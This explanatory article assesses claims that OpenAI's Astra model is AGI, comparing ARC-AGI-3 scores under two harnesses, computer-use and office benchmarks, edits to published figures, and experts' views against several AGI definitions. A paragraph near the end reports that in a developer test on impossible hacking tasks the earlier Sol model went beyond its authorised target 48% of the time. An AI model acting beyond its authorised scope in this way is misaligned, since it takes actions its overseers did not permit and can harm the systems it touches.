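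Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI was preparing to offer its shares to the public, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that Huang's post also called for 400,000 more chips to go online, and that he had recently described the term as more or less meaningless. Microsoft's payments, at least, no longer depended on a claim of AGI. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to give the executives' opinions little weight and look at the test results.

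Reporters who checked the claim against OpenAI's definition used different versions of it. Forlini's version requires a system to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, whereas OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform people at *most* of it. Information Age leaves out "highly" before "autonomous", and The Next Web used OpenAI's other phrase, about systems generally smarter than humans. A system that outperformed people at 60% of economically valuable work would meet the charter's definition but not Forlini's, and people would disagree about whether it was generally smarter than humans.

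### One model, two scores

Astra's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

Suppose that a game has a door that opens only after the player touches two switches in the right order. A turn goes like this:

1. Astra receives a picture of the game as text and reasons privately. It suspects the left switch and rules out two other explanations.
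2. It chooses an action and can write a short visible note, such as "left switch first".
3. The standard harness now discards the private reasoning. On the next turn Astra sees the new picture and whatever it chose to note. If it didn't write down the two explanations it ruled out, it may waste moves testing them again.
4. After many turns the record gets too long. In July, OpenAI described the official harness as dropping the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so a lesson from the first level could vanish by the fifth.

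ARC Prize calls the other harness the Provider Adapter. It keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, in a form outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the model summarises it and carries on, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had already tried both settings on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, the tripling that the company advertised. Some reports compared the 38.3% with the official score of 7.8%, which exaggerates the gain because the official score came from the private games.

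ARC Prize ran Astra on the private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Here are four of them, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
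| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the bottom row, the adapter adds more than 60 points even though the effort is set to none, which should leave Astra little private reasoning to keep. Retained reasoning therefore can't easily explain the whole gain. A better record of what happened earlier in the game may account for much of it, but ARC Prize did not test the two settings separately.

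The lower scores seem to come mostly from games that Astra never finished, rather than games it finished slowly. Including the public games, ARC Prize found that Astra solved 167 of a possible 480 combinations of game and effort level (80 games at six levels) with both harnesses. Since Astra solved nearly everything with the adapter, it probably left most of the 480 unfinished without it. ARC Prize also observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

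The table also explains why OpenAI gave two different scores. A draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats this as a discrepancy in the data. The two figures match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it reports the best score at any effort. Picking the best of six runs favors the model slightly, but the difference here is only 1.3 points.

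### Which score measures Astra

Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness is the appropriate score for comparing models. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but only Astra had the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's own launch coverage on this point. With the standard harness, the increase from 7.8% to 62.7% between one OpenAI model and the next is still very large. The same article mentions that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so Astra is not the only model to have finished the games with help.

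Another reason ARC Prize keeps the standard harness is that it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Choosing what to write down is a skill, one that a nurse relies on when handing over a ward at the end of a shift. A model that needs its entire train of thought preserved may have understood the game less well than one that can summarize the rules in three lines.

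On the other hand, the people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier reasoning, and the adapter gives Astra roughly the same ability without telling it anything about the games. OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so deleting it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

Live Science calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, while The Next Web says it uses documented features open to any developer. Both can be true, because a customer can switch the features on for an OpenAI model, but Anthropic can't use them to run Claude. Chollet had said in July that settings available to every customer are acceptable, and by that rule the 99.9% result counts.

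The score with retained reasoning and compaction is also more relevant to whether Astra is AGI, because definitions of AGI apply to whole systems and OpenAI deploys both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. A developer who connects to Astra without those features may get performance closer to that of the system that scored 62.7%.

Even the lower score may be better than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. ARC Prize's baseline is stricter because it leaves out people who gave up. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra still needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

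It was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covered one attempt at each of the 55 private games. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus if they solved it.

ARC Prize did not treat the score as proof of AGI, as it had warned when it launched the test. It called the result a major milestone but wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not enough evidence yet to call the model AGI. Walsh points out that the test measures how well a system adapts to something new and leaves out many other parts of intelligence.

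### Computer use and office work

Brockman based his claim on computer use, so results on computer tasks are more relevant to it than results on games. Those tasks show a much smaller improvement than the games do.

On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7%. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. The scores include partial credit, so Astra may have fully completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. For example, a model that finds an invoice, enters the amount and attaches the file but doesn't send the form could earn most of the marks, even though the invoice would remain unpaid. OpenAI used only tasks that work without internet access.

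AutomationBench tests whether agents can complete business processes that run across several applications. Astra scored 41.4%, more than twice Sol's 18.1% and ten points above Claude Fable 5.1. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, it scored 59.3%, compared with 55.5% for Opus 5. OpenAI's tables include neither the scoring rules for these two tests nor a human score. Without a human score, readers can't tell whether 41.4% is far below what an office worker would score or close to it.

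The launch tables omit GDPval, OpenAI's own comparison of models with experienced professionals, although it was the obvious test to cite for a claim about economically valuable work. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2, which also draws tasks from 44 occupations. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than Sol, the model it replaced, and The Next Web puts the loss at roughly 80 Elo points. Elo ratings are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale an 80-point gap means that graders would prefer Sol's work about 61% of the time.

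That is a surprising result for a model whose maker advertises a step change in professional work. An Elo rating compares models with each other, so the result doesn't show that Astra is worse than people at these tasks. Artificial Analysis also recorded a gain of about 80 points in knowledge work over long periods, and losses in banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Abilities changed unevenly even between two versions from the same company.

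Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol. The firm replaced that edition the following day with one that has harder tasks and more private questions, so the tie may be due as much to the old test as to the models.

The measured rate of false statements also depends more on the choice of test than on the model. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal benchmark. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51% on its own test of knowledge, down from 92% for Sol. Both tests show a large improvement, but they give very different impressions of how often Astra is wrong. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI hadn't even published the number of questions in its benchmark.

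The published figures also changed. The Next Web reports that Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found five changed metrics. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day of launch, and Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test fell by almost ten points before partly recovering. Reuel and Hardy accuse OpenAI of re-running tests until the numbers improve. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run, and two of the edits favoured Anthropic. Whatever the reason for the changes, differences of two or three points in that post are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

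Computer use might satisfy the autonomy part of the charter's definition. OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps in its instructions, keeps working while it waits for an answer and stops for approval before consequential decisions. If this is accurate, Astra has what a system needs to work well as a collaborator, according to DeepMind's 2023 paper. In a test involving impossible hacking tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. These results come from the developer's own tests, though, and by early October OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

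### What outsiders made of it

Gary Marcus praised the model but criticised the claim that it is AGI. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum user, gleem, quotes him as finding Astra impressive and "extraordinarily vindicating". He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself something similar during the games, a compact shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Marcus replied to Huang that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

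*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, takes the opposite view and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped write the ten-ability definition and then switched to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which are closer to superintelligence. Forrester has the order wrong, because the bet dates from December 2024 and the definition from 2025. But it is right that the bet is the harder standard, so a system could fail the tasks and still be AGI under the definition Marcus signed. Roytburg confuses the two standards when she presents the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do. Marcus and Brundage themselves say that ordinary adults can do only four of them.

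Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The record of earlier models makes that a fairly safe prediction, but he didn't give an example. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. That goes too far, because some definitions are precise enough to test. The problem in September was that hardly anyone had run the tests.

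The evidence is stronger in mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called it the "end of one era, start of another". OpenAI chose that quotation for the science section of its launch post, so it is not a verdict on AGI. A model can make major advances in mathematics and still struggle with office tasks such as handling a firm's invoices.

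Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". In his own trial, GPT-5.6 moved his playlists from one music service to another, but he had to supervise it for three hours. That result doesn't count against Astra, which is a different model.

Halperin also argues from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, they would demand a higher return for lending. He estimates that each extra point of growth should add about a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation), so growth of 10% would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates barely moved when Astra was released. Halperin also cites two MIT economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term yields on American government debt have on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

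This is a reasonable test of whether investors expect transformative AI but a poor test of AGI. A system could match people at most mental work and still spread slowly through the economy, and investors may be wrong.

### Astra against the definitions

In the table below, "not tested" means there appears to be no published test of Astra against the whole definition. It does not mean that Astra failed.

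Astra comes closest to a known failure on the ten-ability score, because the score's memory tests switch off the aids that a language model needs to remember an earlier session. Codex now lets Astra write notes during a long job and search its earlier work. These features are useful, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class them as a contortion, meaning a workaround that hides a missing ability. A zero for storing memories would limit Astra's total to 90%.

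For the charter, the missing piece is a comparison with people, and physical work counts too, which Astra can't do without a robot.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet: learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not tested as a whole; benchmark passed | Human-level efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, 62.7% with the standard harness; no test of most other skills or of keeping them |
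| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not tested | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, both without a human score; no GDPval result at launch |
| DeepMind's levels: "Competent AGI", at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not tested | Very strong in mathematics, but no percentiles against skilled adults across a broad set of tasks |
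| Ten-ability score: 100% | Not tested; probably not met | No published total; long-term memory storage probably still at or near zero |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Not tested as a single system | Earlier models probably passed three of the four tests; no known run of Montezuma's Revenge by Astra; question still open in late October 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Not tested | No known attempt by Astra at the two-hour conversation test or the model Ferrari; question still open in late October 2026 |
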